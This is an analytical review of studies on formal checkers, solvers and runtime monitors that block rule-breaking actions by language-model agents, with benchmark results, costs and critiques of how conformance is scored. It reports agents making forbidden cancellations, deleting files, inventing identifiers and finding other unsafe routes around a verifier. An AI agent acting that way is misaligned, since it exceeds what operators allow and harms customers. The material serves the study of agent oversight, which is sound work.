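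The 10% for o1-preview is out of date. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, tested GPT-5 on the harder version of the test, in which the agent must collect the information itself, and it scored 21.2%. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mem2Evolve*, report 38.7% for GPT-5-Chat with a direct prompt, but they call this score "Pass@1" rather than the final pass rate, so it may not be comparable. Smaller models still do badly. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, obtained between 7.2% and 15.0% from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with several common ways of prompting an agent. None of these figures is for a leading model of late 2026, which would probably score higher.

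Methods other than Hao and colleagues' also raise the score. Zhu and colleagues trained an open-weight model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for satisfying the benchmark's constraints. Jeong and colleagues have the model build the plan one condition at a time, and at each step show it only options that satisfy the constraints. *TriFlow* (2025) divides the work among several agents that retrieve options, write a plan and refine it in up to eight rounds. An earlier system, LLM-Modulo, combines a language model with external critics and verifiers. Hao and colleagues quote its scores as 20% with GPT-4-Turbo and 65% with o1-preview.

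| Language model | How the system finds a plan | Final pass rate (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Model alone, information supplied | 4.4 | Hao and colleagues |
| o1-preview | Model alone, information supplied | 10.0 | Hao and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Model with search tools | 21.2 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | Model with search tools, after training on the task | 56.9 | Zhu and colleagues |
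| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Model chooses among filtered options | 61.7 | Jeong and colleagues |
| o1-preview | Model with critics and verifiers (LLM-Modulo) | 65 | Hao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Several agents with rounds of refinement | 91.1 | *TriFlow* |
| Claude 3 Opus | Z3 solver | 93.9 | Hao and colleagues |

The rows mix validation and test results, but this probably makes little difference. The solver system scored almost the same on both sets, and so did *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), a multi-agent planner with an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 52.8% on validation and 52.7% on test.

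The solver's score is still the highest in the table, and Hao and colleagues achieved it with a 2024 model. GPT-4 reached 97.0% on the test set when they had it summarise each request in a fixed format before writing the instructions. The advantage over unaided models has narrowed, though, and TriFlow came within a few points of the solver.

### Writing formal code compared with planning directly

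Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, provide a less favourable test. They took two standard planning problems and added a one-sentence constraint to each. In BlocksWorld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. In CoinCollector, an agent walks through a house to find a coin. Imagine that a red block is on top of a blue one, a yellow block stands next to them, and the task is to swap the red and blue blocks. The constraints fall into four categories:

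- **Initial constraints** change the starting situation. For example, all three blocks are on the table.
- **Goal constraints** change the desired result. For example, all three blocks should end up on the table.
- **Action constraints** limit the order of actions. For example, if the agent moves the red block, it must move the yellow one immediately afterwards.
- **State constraints** limit the situations that a plan may pass through. For example, once the agent starts, no stack may be more than one block high. In this puzzle, that rules out every plan.

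Action and state constraints are the most similar to norms. For example, the norm "Check the flown status before cancelling" limits the order of actions in the same way.

The researchers asked each language model either to write the plan directly or to write formal code that a solver could turn into a plan. They tried four formal languages: PDDL; PDDL3, an extension with its own syntax for constraints; Python code for Z3; and LTL, which they used only for CoinCollector. They compared three ways of producing the code. In generation, the model wrote all of it at once. In editing, it first wrote code for the puzzle without the constraint, then proposed a change and rewrote the code. In revision, it had up to three attempts to fix the code in response to error messages. A validator tested each plan against a correct description of the constrained puzzle.

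Adding a one-sentence constraint often halved the share of correct plans. Even with Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model in the study, performance fell by around 30%. Planning directly was more accurate overall than writing formal code, with or without the constraint. Formal code was competitive when Gemini or the larger DeepSeek models wrote it, and when the models could revise it after errors. PDDL worked better than Z3 code in most cases. PDDL3 was designed for constraints but did worse than ordinary PDDL because the models made more syntax errors in it.

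Formal code had an advantage when the puzzles became larger or less familiar. With 50 blocks, the accuracy of nearly every model fell sharply, but less with formal code than with direct planning. When the researchers replaced all the names with nonsense words, formal code held up well but direct planning collapsed, which suggests that the models had partly memorised BlocksWorld. But adding a constraint to the renamed puzzles cut the accuracy of formal code by two thirds or more for every model.

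These results seem to conflict with those of Hao and colleagues, whose system also wrote code for Z3. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Hao and colleagues supplied code for almost every type of constraint in the test, while Huang and colleagues supplied a single example and then added a constraint that the model had to formalize itself. A solver also helps less with a puzzle of a few blocks than with a trip that has thousands of possible combinations of flights, hotels and restaurants. Letting a solver write the plan therefore seems to help when the search is hard and the types of constraint are known in advance. Many company policies meet the second condition, since they change slowly and an expert can formalize them once, but fewer require a hard search.

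### Vague requests and incomplete information

Critics also object that travel benchmarks and puzzles suit solvers unusually well, because the constraints are precise and the necessary facts are available from the start. Norms often contain words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate", and they leave exceptions unstated. *CRAFT* (2026), which presents a route-planning system, adds that TravelPlanner supplies travel times in a table, so a system can get a perfect score without working out a route. It also points out that when a language model only translates requests for a fixed solver, users can state problems more easily, but the solver still handles only the constraints it was built for.

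Hao and colleagues partly address this by testing the method in four other domains, using prompts that contained one travel example and a few lines about the new problem. Over 25 cases in each domain, GPT-4o with the solver found the best solution in 92% of cases for picking blocks, 92% for allocating tasks, 100% for the travelling salesman problem and 72% for moving around a warehouse. GPT-4o with tools but no solver found it in 4% of the block-picking cases and in none of the others. This is good evidence that the method is not limited to travel. But all four domains have exact rules and a numerical measure of the best solution, so the results don't address the objection about vagueness.

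Evidence from real travellers is more directly relevant and counts against the solvers. In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 300,000 requests to a planning service run by Trip.com. Only 22.4% of users filled in the detailed list of constraints that most benchmarks assume. Another 39.3% gave little more than a destination and trip length, and 38.3% wrote a request in their own words.

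The researchers then tested several planning methods with GPT-5.4. One was NESY, a solver-based method from ChinaTravel, a benchmark of 1,154 travel requests covering ten cities. A feasible plan had to pass a format check, which also covers the accuracy of names and times, and then a commonsense check. On the free-form requests, only 1.8% of NESY's plans passed the format check, or about 4 out of 219. All of those also passed the commonsense check, so that score alone would make the method look perfect. GPT-5.4 without a solver produced feasible plans for about 70% of these requests, and LLM-Modulo for about 82%. On the requests with structured preferences, NESY's feasible share rose to about 57%, but GPT-5.4 alone reached about 76%.

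Qu and colleagues explain that the solver-based methods turned vague wishes into strict requirements, which left few or no possible plans. For example, a wish for a relaxed trip might become a limit of two attractions a day, which could conflict with the traveller's own list of sights. A designer could have the solver maximise such preferences instead of enforcing them, but someone would still have to decide which statements are preferences. Someone would have to make the same decision about norms, where a mistake may permit a violation.

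Models that plan without a solver also struggle with vague wishes. In *TREK* (2026), another travel benchmark, GPT-5.6 wrote physically possible plans for 86.3% of the solvable tasks, but satisfied all of the traveller's stated and implied needs in only 50.7%. The comparison by Qu and colleagues suggests that these models usually return a usable plan that misses some of the wishes, whereas the solver-based methods often return nothing usable.

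A solver is also harder to use in customer service, because the agent often learns the important facts halfway through a conversation, for example when an airline customer reveals a second booking or changes their mind. Hao and colleagues' system, by contrast, can look up every flight and hotel before it starts to plan. A solver for customer service would need either a plan with branches for these possibilities, like those in Soteria, or a new search each time the facts change.

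### Finding a plan and checking one

The gains on TravelPlanner are weak evidence of what a checker adds to a language model's own plans. A perfect checker would have accepted the 18 correct plans among the 180 that o1-preview wrote for the validation set and rejected the other 162. No traveller would have received a faulty itinerary, but the final pass rate would still have been 10%. To reach 93%, a system has to find more than 140 correct plans that the model did not write.

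A checker can help with this if the model gets to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and one that succeeds 4.4% of the time would have a 30% chance. Real attempts are not independent. A model that fails on a difficult request will probably fail on it again, although a checker's feedback can help it improve. In either case, the result depends heavily on how well the model plans. With a solver, success depends instead on whether the model states the problem correctly and whether the solver finishes in time. Hao and colleagues allowed 30 minutes for each request, and only 1.3% of requests exceeded the limit.

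LLM-Modulo offers a rough comparison, because its language model still writes the plans and the critics respond to them. It reached 20% with GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4 alone and about 90% for GPT-4 with the solver. The models and set-ups differ, but most of the improvement here evidently came from the solver's search. LLM-Modulo raised o1-preview's score from 10% to 65%, so feedback from a checker helped the stronger planner much more. Hao and colleagues did not run their system with o1-preview because the model was too slow.

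Their study did test a version without the solver, on impossible requests, and success on the Christmas trips fell from 78.6% to 25.2%. However, the solver had found the plans, identified the clashing constraints and confirmed that each revised request was feasible, so removing it took away all three functions. The version without it also had only one round of suggestions instead of ten. The drop shows that the solver was valuable, but not how much of its value came from checking rather than search. Separating the two requires experiments in which the language model writes every plan and only the checker changes.

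## The case that checking is paid for in unfinished tasks, tokens and time

In several studies that come close to that design, the language model does all the planning and a second component can only block its actions. Sceptics conclude from these studies that blocking a bad action does not produce a good one. After a block, the agent has to work out what it did wrong, find a permitted way to reach the goal, and carry it out before it runs out of turns. The operator pays for the extra text this generates, and the customer waits longer.

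Some simple accounting shows which losses to expect. Suppose that a checker stops every violation, and sort the tasks by how the agent would have fared without it. It would have completed a share s safely and a share u with a violation, and it would have failed a share w after breaking a rule. With the checker, the agent completes a share r of the tasks in u and a share q of the tasks in w by finding a permitted route after the block. It also loses a share f of the tasks in s, for example because the checker wrongly blocks a permitted call. Then:

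- change in task completion = qw − (1 − r)u − fs
- change in safe success = qw + ru − fs

Task completion can fall even if the checker makes no mistakes, because the agent no longer finishes some tasks that it used to complete by breaking a rule. Many operators would accept that. Safe success can fall only if the checker disrupts tasks that the agent would have completed properly, which no operator wants.

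### The Verifier Tax experiment

The main evidence for the sceptical view comes from Sah and colleagues, who reported their results in March 2026. They compared three agents on τ-bench:

- **Tool-Calling** has no verifier, and every call that the model proposes runs immediately.
- **Triad** divides each turn into three steps. A planner chooses the next step, an actor writes the tool call or reply, and a verifier approves or rejects it.
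- **Triad-Safety** works the same way, but the verifier's prompt also contains the policy's procedural rules.

After a rejection, the actor reads the reason and tries again. If the verifier rejects three proposals in one turn, the system lets the last one through so that the conversation can continue. The researchers tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and ran each agent three times on all 165 tasks, which makes 2,970 episodes. A script then searched the records for violations. The results, in percent, were:

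| Model and tasks | Completion, Tool-Calling | Completion, Triad | Completion, Triad-Safety | Safe success, Tool-Calling | Safe success, Triad | Safe success, Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 25.3 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 20.0 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 |

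With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the proposals that broke a rule. Yet safe success was above 5% in only one of the twelve settings. Sah and colleagues report that the recovery rate, the chance that an agent completes a task after at least one intervention, ranged from almost zero to 21%. The two agents with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as Tool-Calling, an overhead the researchers call the verifier tax.

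Dantas and colleagues give the common interpretation of the study, which is that blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks safely completed in most settings because the agents found other unsafe routes. They rate the certainty of this finding as very low because nobody has replicated it. The interpretation also has problems that replication would not solve.

### What the experiment can support

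The verifier in this study is an LLM judge, not a formal checker. The same small model proposes each action and then judges it under a different prompt, which instructs it to approve every call that only looks up data. Most of the remaining violations on retail tasks involved details that the agent had made up instead of getting them from the customer or the database, and an agent can do this in a lookup. The verifier was therefore instructed to approve some violations, which probably explains how it could intercept 94% of the bad proposals it was looking for while almost every completed task still contained a violation. Sah and colleagues recommend, but did not test, a formal check in which a program compares each identifier with the results of earlier tool calls.

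Safe success was also close to zero without a verifier (s was at most 2.6%), so the agents had almost none to lose. It did not fall in any of the eight comparisons with Tool-Calling, and for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks it rose from one episode in 150 to seven or eight. Overall completion changed by between −3.4 and +2.6 percentage points. The largest fall, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, depends on the 30-turn limit. If only the first 15 turns count, Triad-Safety completed 20.7% of these tasks and Tool-Calling 17.3%.

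The low recovery rates also need to be compared with how often the agents finish tasks without any rejection. Across the 1,980 episodes with a verifier, the agents completed 21.3% of tasks without rejections or tool errors, and 18.7% when the verifier rejected at least one proposal but no tool returned an error. They completed 13.1% with tool errors alone and 7.7% with both. The agents failed about four in five tasks even when nothing went wrong, and a rejection alone made little difference. Some of the recovery rates are also based on very few cases. GPT-OSS-20B's recovery rate of zero after safety rejections on retail tasks comes from only three rejections, while on airline tasks it recovered from 32% of 25.

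The agents also rarely got stuck on repeated rejections. More than 95% of the time, the actor produced something the verifier accepted after a single rejection. Only 28 episodes had three rejections in a row, and ending those episodes as failures would have changed the outcome of just one.

The experiment therefore supports only the narrower claims that the verifier rarely turned an unsafe run into a safe success, at least with models of this size, and that it greatly increased token use. On airline tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, the average episode grew from 32,500 tokens to 90,100. The number of model calls rose less, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, but each call included a longer record that now contained plans and verdicts. Tool-Calling lacks the planner as well as the verifier, so part of the increase comes from planning, and verification alone must account for less than the total.

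### A solver in place of the judge

Also in March 2026, Winston and colleagues tested a checker that uses a real solver, Z3. They ran the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench four times each, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer. For every restricted tool, an expert lists the facts that permission depends on, such as the time of booking. GPT-4o extracts these facts from the conversation for Z3.

Without the checker, about half of the agent's write calls (calls that change the database) were invalid. With it, the share fell to 29%, and the agent also made fewer valid write calls. The number of invalid calls must therefore have fallen by at least 59%. If the agent originally made V valid and V invalid calls, then with the checker it made fewer than V valid calls, and only 0.29/0.71 ≈ 0.41 invalid calls for each valid one.

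Task completion stayed about the same, improving slightly. Blocking wrong calls evidently helped at least as much as losing correct ones hurt, perhaps because nearly half of the airline tasks require a refusal. The agent was also more consistent with the checker. Its pass^k score fell by 26% from one trial to four, compared with 40% without the checker. If both agents had started from the same rate, the one with the checker would have been about 23% more likely to succeed in all four trials.

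A solver is sound if its verdicts always follow from the constraints it receives, and nobody suggests that Z3 made mistakes here. Invalid calls could still get through for other reasons, such as under-constrained formal rules. One encoding, for example, allowed early cancellations without prohibiting late ones. Winston and colleagues repaired the gaps they found, but they may have missed some.

The facts may also be wrong. Suppose a customer who booked three days ago claims to have booked ten hours ago, and GPT-4o records ten hours. Z3 will correctly conclude that a booking made ten hours ago may be cancelled, and the agent will cancel a booking that isn't eligible. The solver guarantees only that the verdict fits the facts the language model extracted.

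A third reason is the condition that the solver tests. Let P be the policy, F the extracted facts and a the statement that the policy allows the call. The call runs if P ∧ F ∧ a is satisfiable, so the checker blocks it only if the policy and the facts together rule out permission. If late cancellation requires insurance and no constraint fixes whether the customer has it, Z3 can treat the customer as insured. A stricter checker would allow the call only if P ∧ F ∧ ¬a is unsatisfiable, which means that permission follows from the policy and the known facts. But this checker would also block permitted calls whenever a fact was missing, and so leave more tasks unfinished. Winston and colleagues reduce the problem by listing the facts that GPT-4o must supply for each tool.

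Finally, some of the invalid calls may have broken no rule. Winston and colleagues seem to have compared the agent's write calls with those the benchmark expects. Booking the wrong flight for a customer is an invalid call by this standard, but no refund or cancellation policy forbids it. The 29% is therefore probably higher than the share of calls that violated the policy. Winston and colleagues do not report how many invalid calls each of these causes explains.

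### Tasks that blocking rescues

The strongest evidence against the sceptical view comes from a simpler checker. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that in 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the agent left the database in the wrong state without any tool returning an error. After a forbidden cancellation, for instance, the agent gets no sign that the task can no longer be put right.

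Reddy and colleagues wrote four short programs, called gates, that use neither a language model nor a solver. Before a write call runs, a gate reads the database and tests one policy rule, such as whether a reservation meets the conditions for cancellation. If the call fails the test, the gate blocks it and returns a reason. The gates raised task completion from 29.6% to 42.0% over five trials per task, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a second test with fifteen new trials per task. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five trials of the first test rose from 8% to 26%, which agrees with the steadier results that Winston and colleagues found.

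Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked at least one call, where completion rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. In one task, the customer lies about a booking to get it cancelled. Agents with the gates passed all 16 attempts, while agents without them passed at most once in 16, because the gate takes the facts from the database, not the conversation.

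The same study also supports the sceptics. Two thirds of the attempts at the 26 tasks still failed. In one task, the agent repeatedly hit the same gate and failed all five times. All 161 blocks by the cancellation gate were right, but 40 of the 42 blocks by the baggage gate stopped a call that the benchmark's own solution contains. A checker that applies fixed logic can therefore be wrong in 95% of its blocks if the person who wrote the rule made a mistake. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already enforce most of the policy, completion fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with another set of gates. The difference could be chance, but Reddy and colleagues trace most of it to an error in a gate that blocked corrected calls.

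### Tasks that blocking loses

He and colleagues argue that safety need not reduce completion, but their results for other systems suggest that it often does when the agent has no verified plan. Two of their baselines, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, block forbidden calls without offering a plan. Raw completion was lower than the unguarded agent's in 17 of the 24 combinations of monitor, model and benchmark, and safe success was lower in 18. The largest loss was for Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks with Agent Behavioral Contracts. Raw completion fell from 53.5% to 35.1%, and safe success fell from 46.5% to 29.8%, a loss of 19 safe completions out of 114.

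Many of the other differences are only one or two tasks, and each agent attempted each task only once. He and colleagues also translated the rules for AgentSpec themselves, and its developers might have done it better. Even so, this is better evidence for the sceptics than the Verifier Tax study, because these agents completed some tasks safely without checking and failed some of those tasks with it.

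This result seems to conflict with those of Kamath and colleagues, who found that AgentSpec raised safe success in all six comparisons. How the agents performed without AgentSpec probably explains much of the difference. The Qwen models in those tests broke rules in most tasks and completed at most about a quarter safely, so u and w could be large while s was small. On the retail tasks of He and colleagues, the unguarded agents already complied in 86% to 90% of cases, so there were few violations to correct, and safe success with AgentSpec fell for all four models. On the airline tasks, where the unguarded agents broke more rules, it rose for three of the four. A blocking monitor thus seems to help most with agents that break many rules, and it may do harm with agents that rarely break them.

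Soteria, which gives its agents a plan to follow after a block, avoided these losses on the customer-service tasks but not on Toolathlon. Without a guardrail, Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks, 5 of them safely. With Soteria it completed 8, all safely. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 7 without a guardrail, 2 of them safely, and 4 with Soteria, all safely. Both models completed more tasks safely with Soteria, but the total number each completed fell by more than a third.

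Whether this is a good exchange depends on what a violation costs. Count each finished task as worth 1 and each task with a violation as a loss of h. The checker is worth using if h is greater than

(tasks completed without it − tasks completed with it) / (tasks with violations without it − tasks with violations with it)

Without Soteria, each Claude model broke at least one rule in 19 of the 43 tasks, and with it they broke none. The threshold is 5/19 (about 0.26) for Opus and 3/19 (about 0.16) for Haiku. Some of the Toolathlon rules forbid serious harm, such as deleting data files, while others require good practice, such as reading a file back after writing it. An operator might well prefer five more finished tasks to perfect compliance with the good-practice rules.

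### Price and delay

The logical check itself takes almost no time. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) timed their monitor on agents that write code and agents that do household tasks. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Testing its conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for the code agents and 1.11 for the household agents, about one nine-thousandth of an average run in both cases. AgentSpec can also require a person to approve an action or a language model to reconsider it, but they did not measure how long either takes. The household agents completed slightly fewer safe instructions with the monitor (54.3%) than without it (58.6%).

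The table compares costs with and without each system.

| System and measure | Without it | With it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria: price per airline task, GPT-5.4-mini | $0.031 | $0.125 | He and colleagues |
| Soteria: price per airline task, Opus 4.6 | $0.318 | $0.796 | He and colleagues |
| Soteria: price per retail task, Opus 4.6 | $0.370 | $0.640 | He and colleagues |
| Soteria: price per Toolathlon task, Opus 4.6 | $0.972 | $0.431 | He and colleagues |
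| Soteria: price per Toolathlon task, Haiku 4.5 | $0.341 | $0.083 | He and colleagues |
| Soteria: raw completion on Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 18.6% | He and colleagues |
| Soteria: raw completion on Toolathlon, Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 9.3% | He and colleagues |
| Soteria: planning time per airline turn, GPT-5.4-mini | none | median 0.53 s, 99th percentile 7.95 s | He and colleagues |
| Soteria: planning time per airline turn, Opus 4.6 | none | median 2.67 s, 99th percentile 7.84 s | He and colleagues |
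| Soteria's monitor: median time per step, GPT-5.4-mini | about 2.5 s | about 1 s | He and colleagues |
| AgentSpec: code agents | 25.4 s per run | 2.83 ms more per check | Wang and colleagues |
| AgentSpec: household agents | 9.82 s per run | 1.11 ms more per check | Wang and colleagues |
| AgentSpec: time per ordinary τ-bench task, Qwen3-32B | 333 s | 409 s | Kamath and colleagues |
| Agent-C: time per ordinary τ-bench task, Qwen3-32B | 333 s | 480 s | Kamath and colleagues |
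| DynaGuard (LLM judge): time per ordinary τ-bench task, Qwen3-32B | 333 s | 494 s | Kamath and colleagues |
| Triad-Safety (LLM judge): tokens per airline task, GPT-OSS-20B | 32,500 | 90,100 | Sah and colleagues |

Each AgentSpec check takes a few milliseconds, but in the tests by Kamath and colleagues the average task took 76 seconds longer. The delay most likely comes after a block, when the agent reads the error message, writes another call and continues the conversation. Some of the extra time may be a good sign, if an agent that would have broken a rule and stopped now goes on to finish the task. Agent-C took 44% longer than the unguarded agent but slightly less time than DynaGuard, which has to run a second language model to reach its verdicts.

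Agent-C is also likely to use more tokens and time with commercial models, because it has to resend the prompt after each rejected call. When Kamath and colleagues tried this method with Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, repeated prompts made up 39% of input tokens. They did not time the commercial models.

In Soteria, too, most of the extra cost comes from writing plans rather than checking them. On airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini cost $0.031 per task without a guardrail, $0.102 with a plan but no verification or monitor, and $0.125 with the full system. For Gemini 3 Flash, the corresponding costs were $0.020, $0.112 and $0.134. He and colleagues explain that the agent writes a new plan at every turn of a conversation. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and on those tasks Soteria cost less than the unguarded agent with all four models. They attribute the saving to fewer wasted steps, but some of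 it may come from agents that stopped before finishing the task.

Dividing the price per task by the safe success rate gives the price of one safe completion, which accounts for tasks that fail. On the customer-service tasks, Soteria raised this price in six of eight cases. On airline tasks, for example, it rose from about 9 to 21 cents for GPT-5.4-mini and from 61 to 90 cents for Opus 4.6. The price fell from 25 to 19 cents for Haiku 4.5 on airline tasks and from 80 to 71 cents for Opus on retail tasks. On Toolathlon, Soteria lowered the price for every model, including from over $8 to about $2.30 for Opus. If an employee has to handle the tasks an agent leaves unfinished, the wages for that work probably matter more than any of these differences.

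The delay in Soteria falls mainly on the customer waiting for a reply. With Opus, the median turn took 2.67 seconds for planning and 1.56 seconds for acting. Steps were faster with the monitor than without it, because the agent spent less time on mistakes and their consequences. However, that comparison measures the monitor's net effect and does not isolate the time its checks take.

Other studies don't report delay. Sah and colleagues count model calls and tokens but not seconds. Reddy and colleagues give no timings either, but their gates are probably fast because they only read the database and evaluate a condition. The omission matters more for Winston and colleagues, who report neither delay nor price. Their checker adds a GPT-4o call and a Z3 run to each restricted tool call, and every retry after a block adds more.

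## The case that the evidence cannot yet support a number

The results so far range from large gains in safe success to clear losses. Some researchers argue that this evidence is too weak to show how much formal checking helps. Most of the studies come from the teams that built the systems, nearly all use simulated tasks, and hardly anyone has tried to replicate them. The most striking result, 100% conformance, is also questionable because researchers often count violations with the same rules that the monitor enforces.

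### How Dantas and colleagues grade the evidence

Dantas and colleagues conducted a systematic review, searching for and selecting studies by a protocol fixed in advance. In May 2026 they ran eight searches on six databases and found 71 separate records. They excluded 24 based on title and abstract, usually because the work involved no language model or no planning, and another 9 after reading the full text. The remaining 38 studies used such different scores, tasks and methods that Dantas and colleagues could not calculate an average effect.

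The reviewers judged each study's risk of bias by asking whether its safety rules matched real risks, whether its baselines were adequate, whether its tests went beyond toy problems, and whether it disclosed failures. Six studies had a low risk of bias, 14 moderate and 12 high. The other six made no testable claim about verification. The four low-risk studies they name are all benchmarks, which measure how agents behave, not what a checker adds. AgentSpec and the Verifier Tax study are in the moderate group.

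The review then rates nine principal claims with GRADE, a system from medicine for grading how certain a body of evidence is. A rating applies to a claim, not to a single study, and describes how close the reported figure probably is to the one that more and larger studies would find. At High, it is very likely to be close. At Moderate, it is probably close but could be quite different. At Low, it may well be substantially different, and at Very Low it probably is. Dantas and colleagues start every claim at High and take off one level for each of these problems:

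- **Study limitations:** the researchers released no code or rules, tested only one family of models, or did not report how much results varied between runs.
- **Inconsistency:** independent studies or benchmarks gave conflicting results.
- **Indirectness:** the tests took place in a simulated or narrow setting that differs from real use.
- **Imprecision:** the claim rests on a single study or too few tasks, or has no confidence interval.

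No claim kept its High rating. Two ended at Moderate, one that no agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark and the other that language models usually write grammatically valid LTL. Neither concerns the effect of a checker. The other seven each lost three levels, for limitations, indirectness and imprecision, and ended at Very Low. These seven include claims both for and against enforcement. One is that enforcement while the agent runs achieves 100% conformance in closed domains, meaning settings with a fixed set of tools and rules. Another is that enforcement lowers the safe success rate.

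The evidence for 100% conformance comes from Agent-C and AgentSpec. AgentSpec reached 100% with household agents and simulated driving, but it prevented only a little over 90% of unsafe actions by agents that write code. The claim is also worded as one about temporal logic, but the review does not classify AgentSpec as a system based on temporal logic. In effect, only Agent-C, a single study of customer service, supports the claim.

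A Very Low rating means that nobody should rely on the reported figure, though it doesn't imply that checking has no effect or that the true effect is smaller.

### Weaknesses in the review

A single reviewer selected the studies and extracted the data. To test the selection, Dantas and colleagues repeated the searches in September 2026, and three of them independently screened the 37 records they found. All three agreed on 32. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.81.

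That is good agreement, but the exercise also exposed gaps. All three raters accepted 11 studies that the review had missed, ten of which had appeared before the original search. All three rejected three papers that are in the review, even though one rater had originally included them. The new search found only 13 of the 38 studies. Nobody repeated the full-text screening, the data extraction or the bias ratings.

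The review makes at least one extraction error that matters here. Kamath and colleagues measured the delay that Agent-C causes with Qwen3-32B, but the review lists this delay as not quantified and concludes that no included study measured the effect on the time a task takes.

The review also omits much of the evidence discussed above. It covers Agent-C, AgentSpec and the Verifier Tax study, but not Soteria, the travel planner by Hao and colleagues, the solver-based checker by Winston and colleagues, or the simple gates that Reddy and colleagues tested after the search had ended.

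Starting every claim at High is also debatable, since GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low. Dantas and colleagues argue that a benchmark with fixed tasks and automatic scoring is closer to a controlled study, and advise readers who disagree to lower every rating by one level. But Low is two levels below High, so starting there would lower the two Moderate claims to Very Low, and all nine claims would then have that rating. For studies of checkers, starting at High seems reasonable, because running the same tasks with and without a checker is an experiment. The other seven claims are rated Very Low either way, because three deductions bring them down to that level even from High.

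The scale also hides differences among the weakest claims, because it has no rating below Very Low. The claim that enforcement lowers safe success was not marked down for inconsistency, even though Agent-C raised safe success on the same benchmark and safe success did not fall in the Verifier Tax study itself. A fourth deduction would have left the claim at Very Low.

By the same method, Soteria would rate Low at best. It might avoid the deduction for study limitations, because it tested models from three companies, published its code and repeated one experiment five times. But it would still lose one level because most of its tasks are simulated and another because it is a single study.

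More studies could raise that rating without making the 100% figure more informative. If ten laboratories ran Soteria with its existing rules, all ten would probably report 100% conformance. The claim would no longer depend on one study, and the figure would be close to what larger studies find. But none of the four deductions accounts for the possibility that the monitor and the score use the same rules.

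### Why a monitor scores 100% on its own rules

Researchers who score a monitor by the same rules it enforces, as in the Agent-C and Soteria studies, will find no violations unless the software has a bug. This is like testing a spelling checker by running it again on text it has just corrected.

Over five runs of Soteria on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, safe success averaged 50.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points. Conformance was 100.0% in every run. *NOMOS* (2026) presents a method for compiling written policies into checks on tool calls. It compares a range of such systems and finds none that reports violation rates scored by an independent checker.

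He and colleagues compared their 98 formulas with the policies clause by clause, to make sure that every rule about changing data that a program could enforce from tool calls had at least one formula. They also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. An airline could sensibly do the same after a trial period, but in an experiment it fits the formulas to the test tasks, so the results do not show how well the formulas would cover new requests. A fairer test would finalize the formulas before trying them on new tasks.

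The restriction to tool calls leaves out part of the policy. The original retail policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a return, but none of Soteria's 33 retail formulas mentions confirmation. An agent could therefore return a customer's order without asking and still score 100%. Sah and colleagues would have counted this as a violation.

Some of the formulas are also too loose. An example plan in the same paper lets insured customers cancel only for health or weather reasons, but the formal cancellation rule accepts any insured booking. Compensation should be $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount regardless of what happened to the flight. A payment of $300 for three passengers on a delayed flight would pass, although the policy allows only $150. Such a mistake would normally leave the wrong data in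 the database, so the task would count as incomplete, but conformance would not fall.

### Missed checks that count against the baselines

Rules that are too strict make the other agents look worse. In the τ²-bench case described earlier, He and colleagues counted the missing flown-status check as a violation even though the benchmark expected the agent to cancel. So an agent can be denied a safe success for skipping a check even when the action itself was allowed.

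Other rules require checks before the agent transfers a customer to a human. An airline agent that has opened a reservation must check whether its flights have been flown before the transfer, and a retail agent that has identified the customer must first look up an order. These steps may save the human some work, but a customer asking about something else loses little if the agent skips them.

Task completion is scored without the formal rules, so it shows how much of Soteria's lead depends on them. The table gives average percentages over the four models. For each model and score, it uses the baseline that did best.

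| Tasks | Best baseline, safe success | Best baseline, task completion | Soteria, either score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 43.0 | 61.0 | 70.0 |
| Retail | 34.2 | 40.6 | 56.8 |
| Toolathlon | 5.2 | 19.8 | 14.0 |
| All three, weighted equally | 27.5 | 40.4 | 46.9 |

Soteria's headline result is that it did 1.7 times as well as the best baselines on safe success. It did only about 1.2 times as well on task completion, and did worse than they did by that measure on Toolathlon. Neither ratio is quite fair, because task completion counts tasks in which the baselines broke an important rule, while safe success excludes some of their tasks because of harmless omissions.

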